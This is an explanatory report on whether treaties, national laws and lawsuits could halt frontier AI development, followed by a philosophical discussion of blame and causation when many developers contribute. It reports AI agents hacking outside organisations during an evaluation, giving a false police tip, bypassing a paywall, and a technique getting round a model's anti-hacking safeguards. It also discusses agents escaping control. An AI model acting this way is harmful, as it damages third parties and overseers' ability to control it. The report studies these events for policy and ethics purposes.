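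China has voiced more support for international rules. It proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, and after the Washington summit it called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi says AI must develop under human control. None of this commits China to a halt, and at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called AI one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to adopt it more widely.

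At the same summit, Trump said AI had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. But he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and that the United States would not allow it, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The American position is the more immediate obstacle to a treaty. A change in that position would show whether China's support for cooperation extends to allowing inspectors in its data centres.

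Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human should be involved in any major military action, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Both sides give up little by agreeing, since few generals want to hand over command, and neither can check whether the other keeps the promise. In the same interview, Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

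Each of the three steps Amodei set out in September is harder than the one before. The last, agreements with authoritarian governments, needs verification that mostly does not exist yet. Within that step, sharing warnings is easiest because it forbids nothing. A cap on the largest training runs would be the next easiest, since satellites can see the data centres those runs need. A ban on research, which Scher and colleagues consider necessary, would be hardest.

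Other governments and campaigners have turned to the United Nations. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The same week, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The General Assembly has set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, but neither can restrict a developer. A year later, world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination but still had no treaty text to consider. The Security Council could in theory impose binding limits, but the United States and China can each veto them.

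On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. He said he would seek support for it in a smaller forum, the G20 group of large economies, when Britain leads it in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and disclosing incidents and accepting independent checks would give countries some of what they need to verify a halt. But Burnham's outline sets no limit on training, and the G20 has no power to enforce one.

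## National laws and courts that could order a stop

A government can stop developers on its own territory without a treaty. A regulator can order a stop if a law gives it that power, or a judge can issue an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. As of late 2026, most existing powers apply to a model's release, while powers over training are mostly still proposals.

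| Law, proposal or lawsuit | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a release? | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Yes, within the EU | Not directly |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | No |
| US export controls | Used against two models in June | Yes, on doubtful legal authority | Only by restricting foreign staff |
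| Senator Sanders's bill | Proposed | Yes, for superintelligence | Yes, for superintelligence |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed | Yes | Yes |
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | Pending | Yes, if they win | Yes, if they win |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest power to take a model off the market. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is close to an order. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer to fix the problem instead.

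These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission has not announced a recall. The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents.

The Commission also depends on developers to report what goes wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on results such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, and a quickly detected break-in may cause none of these.

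The Act is much weaker against training, because it exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission may therefore hear about a large run early, but it has no express power to forbid it. A developer could probably also keep using a recalled model internally to help build the next one.

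### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting pretraining and later stages such as reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

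Neither California's law nor New York's lets the state stop a model. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeated ones, which is very little for companies that spend billions on chips. Both states considered going further. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped it from the final law.

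Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine, so a framework's promise to halt under certain conditions is no longer purely voluntary in California. However, the developer writes the framework, so a company worried about fines can write a weaker one.

### How Washington took Claude Fable 5 offline

The US government has forced a developer to withdraw frontier models, but it used a law written for other purposes. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for everyone.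 Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it did so because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

An American company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. According to David Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

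On 26 June the department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable. It then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The public had been without Fable for almost three weeks.

The Commerce Department imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and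 Russia. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a former State Department lawyer called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The main legal doubt is whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The customer receives only the answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

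The department could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the department's rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks the rules plausibly cover the weights, and arguably some answers, such as those that would help with a cyberattack. But either theory supports a narrower order than one covering every question from every foreigner.

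An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls about a week later, which removed much of the reason for a judge to decide the case. The next developer to receive such a letter may therefore face the same uncertainty.

The order kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from its best models for two weeks, though it did not require the company to stop training. American developers employ many foreign researchers, so a lasting rule of this kind could slow development considerably. It would be a clumsy way to make AI safer, because it may exclude some of the people who know how to fix an unsafe model.

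The choice of target was also suspicious. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and reportedly did not plan to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive amounted to the compulsory advance approval that the executive order had said it was not creating. But the government may not always need compulsion. On 26 June, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request.

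The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2021 settlement, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The settlement shows that an American regulator can have a trained model destroyed, although deleting a model over misused data is far from halting frontier development. In October 2026, the agency demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents.

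### The Sanders bill

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The proposed ban goes further than the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which set conditions for lifting its prohibition.

The effect of such a ban depends on how the law defines superintelligence. Like other capability limits, a definition based on what a finished model can do applies only after somebody has built the model. A definition based on compute would let the department step in sooner, but it would also stop some models that would never have become superintelligent.

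Fines and prison sentences raise a similar problem. They might deter a company that expected to be caught in time, but they would be little use against a system that had already escaped control. The new department would therefore need the power to inspect and stop training runs before that happened.

Sanders has little time to pass the bill in its present form, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. But most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a vote, and overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

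Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that passes (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may cooperate on safety after seeing the consequences of their inaction in the midterms. Even if she is right, Republicans seem much more likely to support testing rules than a permanent ban.

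### Amodei's principles for legislation

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would also allow the government to stop training. Its five principles, as Stanton reports them, are:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
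- Embedded evaluators would have roughly employee-like access at every frontier developer.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In June, shortly before the Fable letter, Amodei asked for a government power to "block or deter deployment". By November he had extended this to training and internal use. That makes the power much stronger, because a developer can use a model for research long before customers see it. Amodei rejects a general halt, but under his proposal a government could come close to imposing one by blocking each new training run.

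That would require the government to find an unacceptable risk each time. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which is understandable because his company had lost its best models for weeks after a confidential letter. But a careful process takes time, and some training runs last only weeks, so the law would need to let officials suspend a run while they investigated, with a quick appeal for the developer.

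A federal law could also override state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks Congress to override state rules only on the safety functions that the federal law covers, leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. If the federal law were weak, even this limited override could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

### Limits on data centres

Governments could instead limit the data centres used for training. In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and local authorities can refuse them planning permission. Both measures are easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence because inspectors can see whether anyone is building.

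A moratorium on construction would leave existing data centres running, and their owners could still replace old chips with better ones. If each year's new chips did 40 percent more work for the same electricity, a data centre that replaced all its chips after two years would have almost twice the computing capacity (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96) without using more power. A limit on total compute would prevent this, but it would also restrict ordinary services unless the government exempted them.

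The US government's November rule on overseas data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), is meant to separate harmless uses of compute from dangerous ones. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. A domestic limit could make a similar distinction.

### The lawsuit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to bar five groups of developers from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division.

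Their claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice counts as unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. The nonprofits argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their property, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the law, but a judge can forbid a practice, including one a company has only proposed.

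Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

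The claim about hacking looks strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal and there are recent examples. The first two practices matter most for a halt, but no statute forbids them, so the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that the research itself is a nuisance or an unfair practice.

### Executives' warnings as evidence

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the defendants' own statements. The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's amended filing for its share sale, dated two days before the lawsuit, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic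 AI incident.

Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, and the developers' statements would make it hard for them to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. The statements are weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Altman's remark is more than a decade old, and Amodei's 25 percent is a personal estimate that covers more than extinction. Companies selling shares also have a legal reason to mention every serious risk, since investors may sue over one they left out.

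If the warnings helped win the case, executives might stop giving them. The public would then know less about what developers believe, although SB 53 would still require large developers to publish their risk assessments.

### What the nonprofits would have to prove

To have standing to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, though the cost of the lawsuit itself does not count. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of such claims in 2024, so the nonprofits are better off in a state court. California, which has sued OpenAI separately, does not have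 to show that it lost money.

The plaintiffs also need evidence against each defendant. The complaint opens with the July attack by OpenAI's agents and four other incidents. OpenAI's systems tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database. Anthropic's models gave a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. None of the five involved Google, Meta or SpaceX, whose lawyers will probably argue that a court should not stop their clients because of what rivals' systems did.

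Proving future harm is harder still. A judge can infer from repeated break-ins that more are likely, but the evidence about extinction consists mainly of arguments and expert opinion. An order matched to the proven harm might require developers to isolate agents from the internet during tests. This would be much narrower than a freeze on new models, but it could prevent some real harm, since the July attack came out of an internal evaluation.

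A freeze would also be hard to write and supervise. The judge would have to decide, for example, whether an improved version of ChatGPT is a new model, and whether an experiment on a small model counts as developing superintelligence. Courts can appoint experts to help. In 2006, a federal court put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons, an arrangement that lasted many years. But doctors broadly agree on what decent medical care requires, while AI researchers have no such agreement about what would make superintelligence safe.

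California judges can refuse to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would draw them into complex economic policy. The developers are likely to argue that the state legislature studied frontier AI and chose disclosure over prohibition when it passed SB 53. That argument helps them but is not decisive, because the California Supreme Court has held that failing to forbid a practice is different from permitting it.

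A trial could take years. To stop development sooner, the nonprofits would need a preliminary injunction. In deciding whether to grant one, a judge would weigh their chance of winning and the harm each side could suffer before the case is decided. The nonprofits would normally also have to provide a financial guarantee to cover the defendants' losses if the order proved wrong. For a freeze on five of the world's richest developers, the guarantee could be billions of dollars, far more than most nonprofits could afford.

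By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. The lawsuit seems unlikely to produce a general freeze, but it could force developers to hand over internal documents about incidents and safeguards, which might help legislators and other plaintiffs.

### Other cases, and a lawsuit against slowing down

State governments have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October and want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Like a treaty requirement to prove safety, that condition would amount to a halt if nobody knew how to meet it.

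OpenAI responded to Florida that rules should apply to the whole industry. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but an order against one developer would leave its rivals free to overtake it. The nonprofits' case avoids part of this problem because it would stop five leading developers together, so none would have to rely on the others' promises to stop.

Meanwhile, Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to pace development. The two lawsuits could in principle both succeed, because antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors but does not forbid obeying a judge. A developer that wants a general slowdown may therefore face less antitrust risk if a court orders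 one over its objections than if it negotiates an agreement with competitors.

### If only one country stops

The effect of a national halt depends on which country imposes it. Suppose that American developers are 24 months away from a dangerous capability and Chinese developers are nine months behind them. If China alone stops, the capability still arrives in 24 months. If the United States alone stops, it arrives in 33 months, provided that Chinese developers keep up their pace. If they slow to half that speed because they can no longer learn from new American models, it takes 66 months.

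An American halt would also reduce some risks immediately. The agents in the nonprofits' complaint all came from American companies, and a halt that covered internal testing would prevent similar accidents with new models. Developers could not easily avoid it by moving abroad, because they would need chips and data centres there, and the United States already controls exports of the most advanced chips. The European Union has less influence over training because no leading developer is based there. It can bar a model from its market, and that threat might persuade a company to make the model safer everywhere.

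The harm from a halt would also depend on what stopped. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the withdrawal of Fable hurt people who defend computers against attacks while Chinese competitors gained ground. That is a good argument against suddenly withdrawing a model that defenders already use, but a halt to new training would let them keep it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot keep frontier AI from spreading, but that the US government could regulate the industry better at home without holding back competition. Their argument supports domestic safety rules more than a long halt, which would eventually end the American lead.

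Congress could limit that loss by passing a halt that expires after six months unless China adopts a comparable one. If China refused, American developers could resume with about three months of a nine-month lead left. If it agreed, each government would still need a way to check what the other's developers were doing.

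## What responsibility means when many contribute and none controls

If treaties, laws and courts all fail to stop frontier AI development and it leads to a disaster, people will ask who was responsible. Each developer could reply that its rivals would have gone ahead anyway, and the American and Chinese governments could say the same about each other. These replies could all be true even though the disaster resulted from human decisions.

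### Four senses of responsibility

People use the word "responsible" in at least four senses. Suppose that an AI agent gets out of a developer's test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies:

| Sense | What makes it true | Who it might be here |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | An act or omission contributed to it | The engineer who started the test |
| Being to blame for it | The person did wrong, knew enough and could have acted differently | The manager who ignored a warning about the test environment |
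| Having a duty to prevent it | A job, a promise or an ability to help | The security team |
| Having to answer for it | Others may demand an explanation, an apology or compensation | The chief executive, even one who started the job a week later |

The engineer followed an approved procedure and had no reason to expect trouble, so causing the death does not make the engineer blameworthy. The new chief executive did nothing to cause the death but still has to explain it to the patient's family.

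The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, warns against letting these senses of responsibility differ too much. If people have to answer for things they could not reasonably see as their responsibility, the prospect of punishment gives them little reason to behave better.

### Why diffuse control seems to rule out blame

People usually think blame requires control. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that to be blamed, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and a sandstorm hides the ground. The vehicle falls into a hole, but nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

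Each developer controls its own part in building dangerous AI, even though no single developer controls whether somebody builds it. OpenAI can't decide whether the world will have dangerous AI, but it can decide whether to train it, as its pauses in 2026 showed. A developer that compares itself to the technician to avoid all blame overlooks this difference. Its lack of control over the outcome may protect it from blame for failing to prevent the whole disaster, but not for its own contribution.

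Ignorance is also a weak excuse, because the developers' executives have been warning of catastrophe for years. They could not have predicted which agent would attack which computer, but Thompson argues that executives can be at fault without such foresight, because some failures are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions.

### The problem of many hands

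When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say that any of them is responsible for it. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed looking instead at what each person caused and chose.

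Finding who is responsible becomes easier if investigators describe the harm more narrowly. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, it might have been impossible to find one person who caused the environmental damage, but Thompson points out that it was more realistic to look for the people who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. In the hospital example, investigators could ask who approved the test before anyone had fixed the environment.

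The 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals. It cited a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared". Thompson objects that nobody can tell from such a sentence who failed to share the information, or which jobs the government should redesign.

Even a thorough investigation may find only modest faults behind an enormous harm. Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance and making them responsible for finding and correcting defects in the organisation. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame, even when the disaster had many causes. The White House accord gives a board committee at each company this kind of role. But a race between companies is a defect that no single company's committee can correct, and nobody has that role for the industry as a whole.

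### The responsibility gap

Matthias writes about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. In one of his examples, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. The parents only switched the robot on. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop and could not have predicted that it would. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap.

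A perfect record of everyone's actions would do much to solve the problem of many hands, because investigators could see what each person contributed. A responsibility gap would remain, because the record would not identify anyone who could have predicted what the machine would do. This gap can arise even when one inventor builds a learning machine alone, and the problem of many hands can arise even with an ordinary program that does exactly what its instructions specify. A frontier AI disaster could easily involve both, since thousands of people help build systems that none of them can fully predict.

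The responsibility gap may be smaller than it seems. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a city can't predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame when it bites someone. Developers know that reinforcement learning sometimes teaches models to exploit loopholes, so they can foresee the kind of harm, if not the details. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without properly advertising their dangers. The same reasoning applies to a developer that gives an unpredictable AI agent access to the internet.

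Matthias, writing in 2004 about lifts, cancer diagnosis and planetary exploration, replies that society has no realistic alternative to such machines. But supporters and opponents of a halt to frontier AI disagree about whether people could do without the next generation of models. Matthias also suggests that when society knowingly adopts a risky technology for its benefits, it accepts the occasional failure, but few of the people frontier AI puts at risk have had a chance to make that decision.

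Developers could also close part of the gap by accepting responsibility in advance. Matthias thinks the operators of ordinary machines already do this when they start a machine and follow its manual. A developer could promise to explain and repair any harm its agents do, including harm nobody could have predicted. This would settle who has to answer, though it would not make anyone blameworthy for an honest accident. The promise would also cover only as much harm as the developer and its insurers could pay for.

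### Companies as agents

If no individual seems responsible enough, perhaps the company is. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with judgments that do not simply repeat those of its members. Suppose that a developer's three directors agree to release a model only if its safety tests are reliable and the model passed them:

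| | Are the tests reliable? | Did the model pass? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

On a board of three directors, a majority thinks the tests are reliable and a majority thinks the model passed them, but a majority opposes the release. If the board votes separately on reliability and on whether the model passed, and acts on the results, the company will release a model that two of the three directors wanted to hold back. The decision belongs to the company in a way that it does not belong to most of the directors.

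List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and has enough control to choose. A frontier developer seems to qualify because it writes a safety framework, tests its models against it, and can decide not to release them. The company can at least have duties and be made to answer for what it did, although critics may doubt that a company without feelings can deserve blame.

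Thompson accepts that organisations can bear some responsibility, but objects to holding only them responsible. Punishing a company hurts the people inside it, so if people punish only the company, the director who voted against the release suffers along with the one who voted for it. List and Pettit do not want to excuse individuals either. In this example, people could blame the company for the release and also ask Director A why the tests seemed reliable.

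### Five developers and two tests of causation

Corporate agency does not solve the problem of many hands between companies. Suppose five developers can each release a dangerous type of model. Society's defences can cope with attacks using one or two such models, but serious harm occurs if three or more developers release one. All five release one before any harm occurs.

Under the usual test of causation, the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If any one of the five developers had held back, the other four would still have been enough to bring about the harm. None of the five is therefore a but-for cause, although there would have been no harm if all of them had held back.

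The results are stranger when the number of releases varies:

| Developers that release | Does the harm occur? | But-for causes | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | None | None |
| 3 | Yes | All 3 | All 3 |
| 4 | Yes | None | All 4 |
| 5 | Yes | None | All 5 |

Suppose a harm occurs only if at least three developers release their models. If exactly three do, each is a cause under the but-for test, because the harm would not have happened without its release. If a fourth developer also releases a model, none of the four is a cause under that test, because the other three releases would have been enough.

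The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that avoids this result in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). He developed it from an idea of the legal theorists Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that act.

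The five developers are A, B, C, D and E. The releases by A, B and C, together with background conditions such as the presence of attackers, were enough to produce the harm. Without A's release, those by B and C would not have been enough. A is therefore a cause, whatever D and E did. The same reasoning applies to every developer, because each belongs to six of the ten possible groups of three. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) discuss an example with the same structure, in which three people vote for a harmful measure that needed only two votes.

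The test does not make everything a cause. A sixth company that makes only chess programs would not be a cause, because any set of companies that is enough to produce the harm with it is also enough without it. If three models had done the harm before D and E released theirs, D and E would not be causes either, just as a fire cannot destroy a house that has already burned down.

Defenders of the but-for test sometimes try to rescue it by describing the harm in more detail. If the harm is described as "an attack with five models", every developer was necessary for it. Wright and Puppe answer that this would make anything, such as a victim's hat, a cause if it were included in the description.

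Wright and Puppe disagree about small contributors. Suppose the harm requires two units of dangerous computing capacity, and a large developer provides two units while a start-up provides one. Wright counts the start-up as a cause because its one unit and one of the large developer's units together make up the required amount. Puppe does not, because the large developer's contribution was enough by itself.

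Wright (2021) reported in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accepted the NESS test and that courts increasingly did too. But the test establishes only who caused the harm. The factory that made the developers' chips and the utility that supplied their electricity may also pass it. Deciding who is to blame still requires asking what each party knew and what else it could have done.

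### Sharing blame without dividing it

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) shows why it is a mistake to divide responsibility for a joint outcome equally among the contributors, such as by holding each of the five developers responsible for 200 deaths if together they cause 1,000. He imagines that 100 trapped miners can be rescued by four people, and that four are already willing to go. A fifth person could join them or save ten different people alone. Dividing the credit equally would give the fifth person 20 lives for joining and only ten for going elsewhere, but joining would save nobody extra and the ten would die.

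Dividing blame has a similar defect. If a sixth developer released the same type of model and the number of deaths stayed the same, each company's share would fall from 200 deaths to about 167. A company should not become less guilty because another company did the same thing. Two people who plan a murder together can each be fully to blame for it, because blame is not a fixed sum. Compensation does have to be divided, since victims should not recover the same loss five times.

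Some contributors are more to blame than others. A developer that released a dangerous model knowing that at least two others would release the same one is much more to blame than an employee who made an honest mistake in one of the model's tests.

### "If we did not build it, someone else would"

Developers can accept that they would be among the causes of a disaster and still deny doing wrong. Their defence has three premises:

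1. If we do not build this system, someone else will build one that is just as dangerous.
2. Our building it therefore makes no difference to the harm.
3. An act that makes no difference to the harm is not wrong.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover opened a 1975 paper on this kind of reasoning with the example of a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did the research, but says somebody else would take the job.

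**The first premise** is a prediction, and developers can rarely be sure of it. A replacement may take months to arrive, which gives people more time to prepare. Rivals may also base their decisions partly on what the others do. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching summary of Glover's paper, calls such effects spirals. For example, a party that loses votes may look hopeless and lose still more. Similarly, a developer that keeps going gives its rivals a reason to do the same, and might make stopping easier for them if it stopped.

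Even a small chance of making a difference can matter. In the five-developer example, one developer's choice is decisive if exactly two of the other four release their models. If each of the four does so independently with probability p, the chance of that is

6 × p² × (1 − p)²

If p is 80 percent, the chance is about 15 percent. If p is 95 percent, the chance is still about 1.4 percent, or about 13,500 expected deaths for a disaster that would kill a million people. Real developers do not choose independently, so the true chance could be higher or lower. Parfit compares such cases to nuclear engineering, where an engineer could reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million.

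The second premise is plausible only for some kinds of harm. Glover distinguishes sharp thresholds, such as the vote that decides an election, from harms that build up gradually, such as pollution. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat 100 beans each. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit has done as much harm as someone who steals one whole lunch.

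If every new model makes hacking slightly easier, each developer, like each bandit, adds some harm however many others there are. If harm occurs only past a threshold that other developers are certain to cross, an extra release may add none. Glover accepted that when an act makes no difference, its consequences do not make it wrong, but he thought such acts were less common than people suppose.

Philosophers disagree most about **the third premise**. Parfit imagines that two people shoot him at the same moment and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. In 1984 he argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On that view, all five developers may act wrongly even if each is certain that the other four will go ahead.

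In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) changed his earlier view and argued that the effects of single acts are enough to explain these cases. He argued that each person ought to hold back if doing so requires no sacrifice and there is any chance that enough others will hold back too. If there is no such chance, he thought blame might depend on people's motives. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a later reply to Parfit's original view, also argues that intentions determine whether such acts are wrong. A developer that builds a dangerous model for profit would then be in a worse moral position than one that builds it hoping to limit the damage.

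### When the replacement would be worse

Many developers would say they do make a difference, because a less careful company would otherwise take their place. This is a better defence, and one of Parfit's examples supports it. In the example, someone has poisoned Parfit, and he is about to die in pain. A second person can save another life, but only by doing something that kills Parfit painlessly a few minutes early. Parfit thinks the second person acts rightly, because Parfit's death was already certain and the act saves someone.

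But the second person had nothing to do with the poisoning, whereas a developer that joins a race helps create the danger it says it is responding to, because its rivals also speed up when they see it gaining on them. To use this defence, a developer would need good evidence that it is safer than whoever would replace it, and that this outweighs the extra pressure it puts on everyone else. Others should assess that evidence too.

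According to Wright and Puppe, a wrongdoer may escape legal responsibility if the victim would almost certainly have suffered the same injury anyway, but only if no other responsible party would have caused it. A person who burns down a house that lightning was about to destroy might benefit from this rule, but not if another arsonist was about to burn it down. When AI developers argue that someone else would have built the same system, they are usually pointing to another party who would also be responsible, so the rule would not excuse them.

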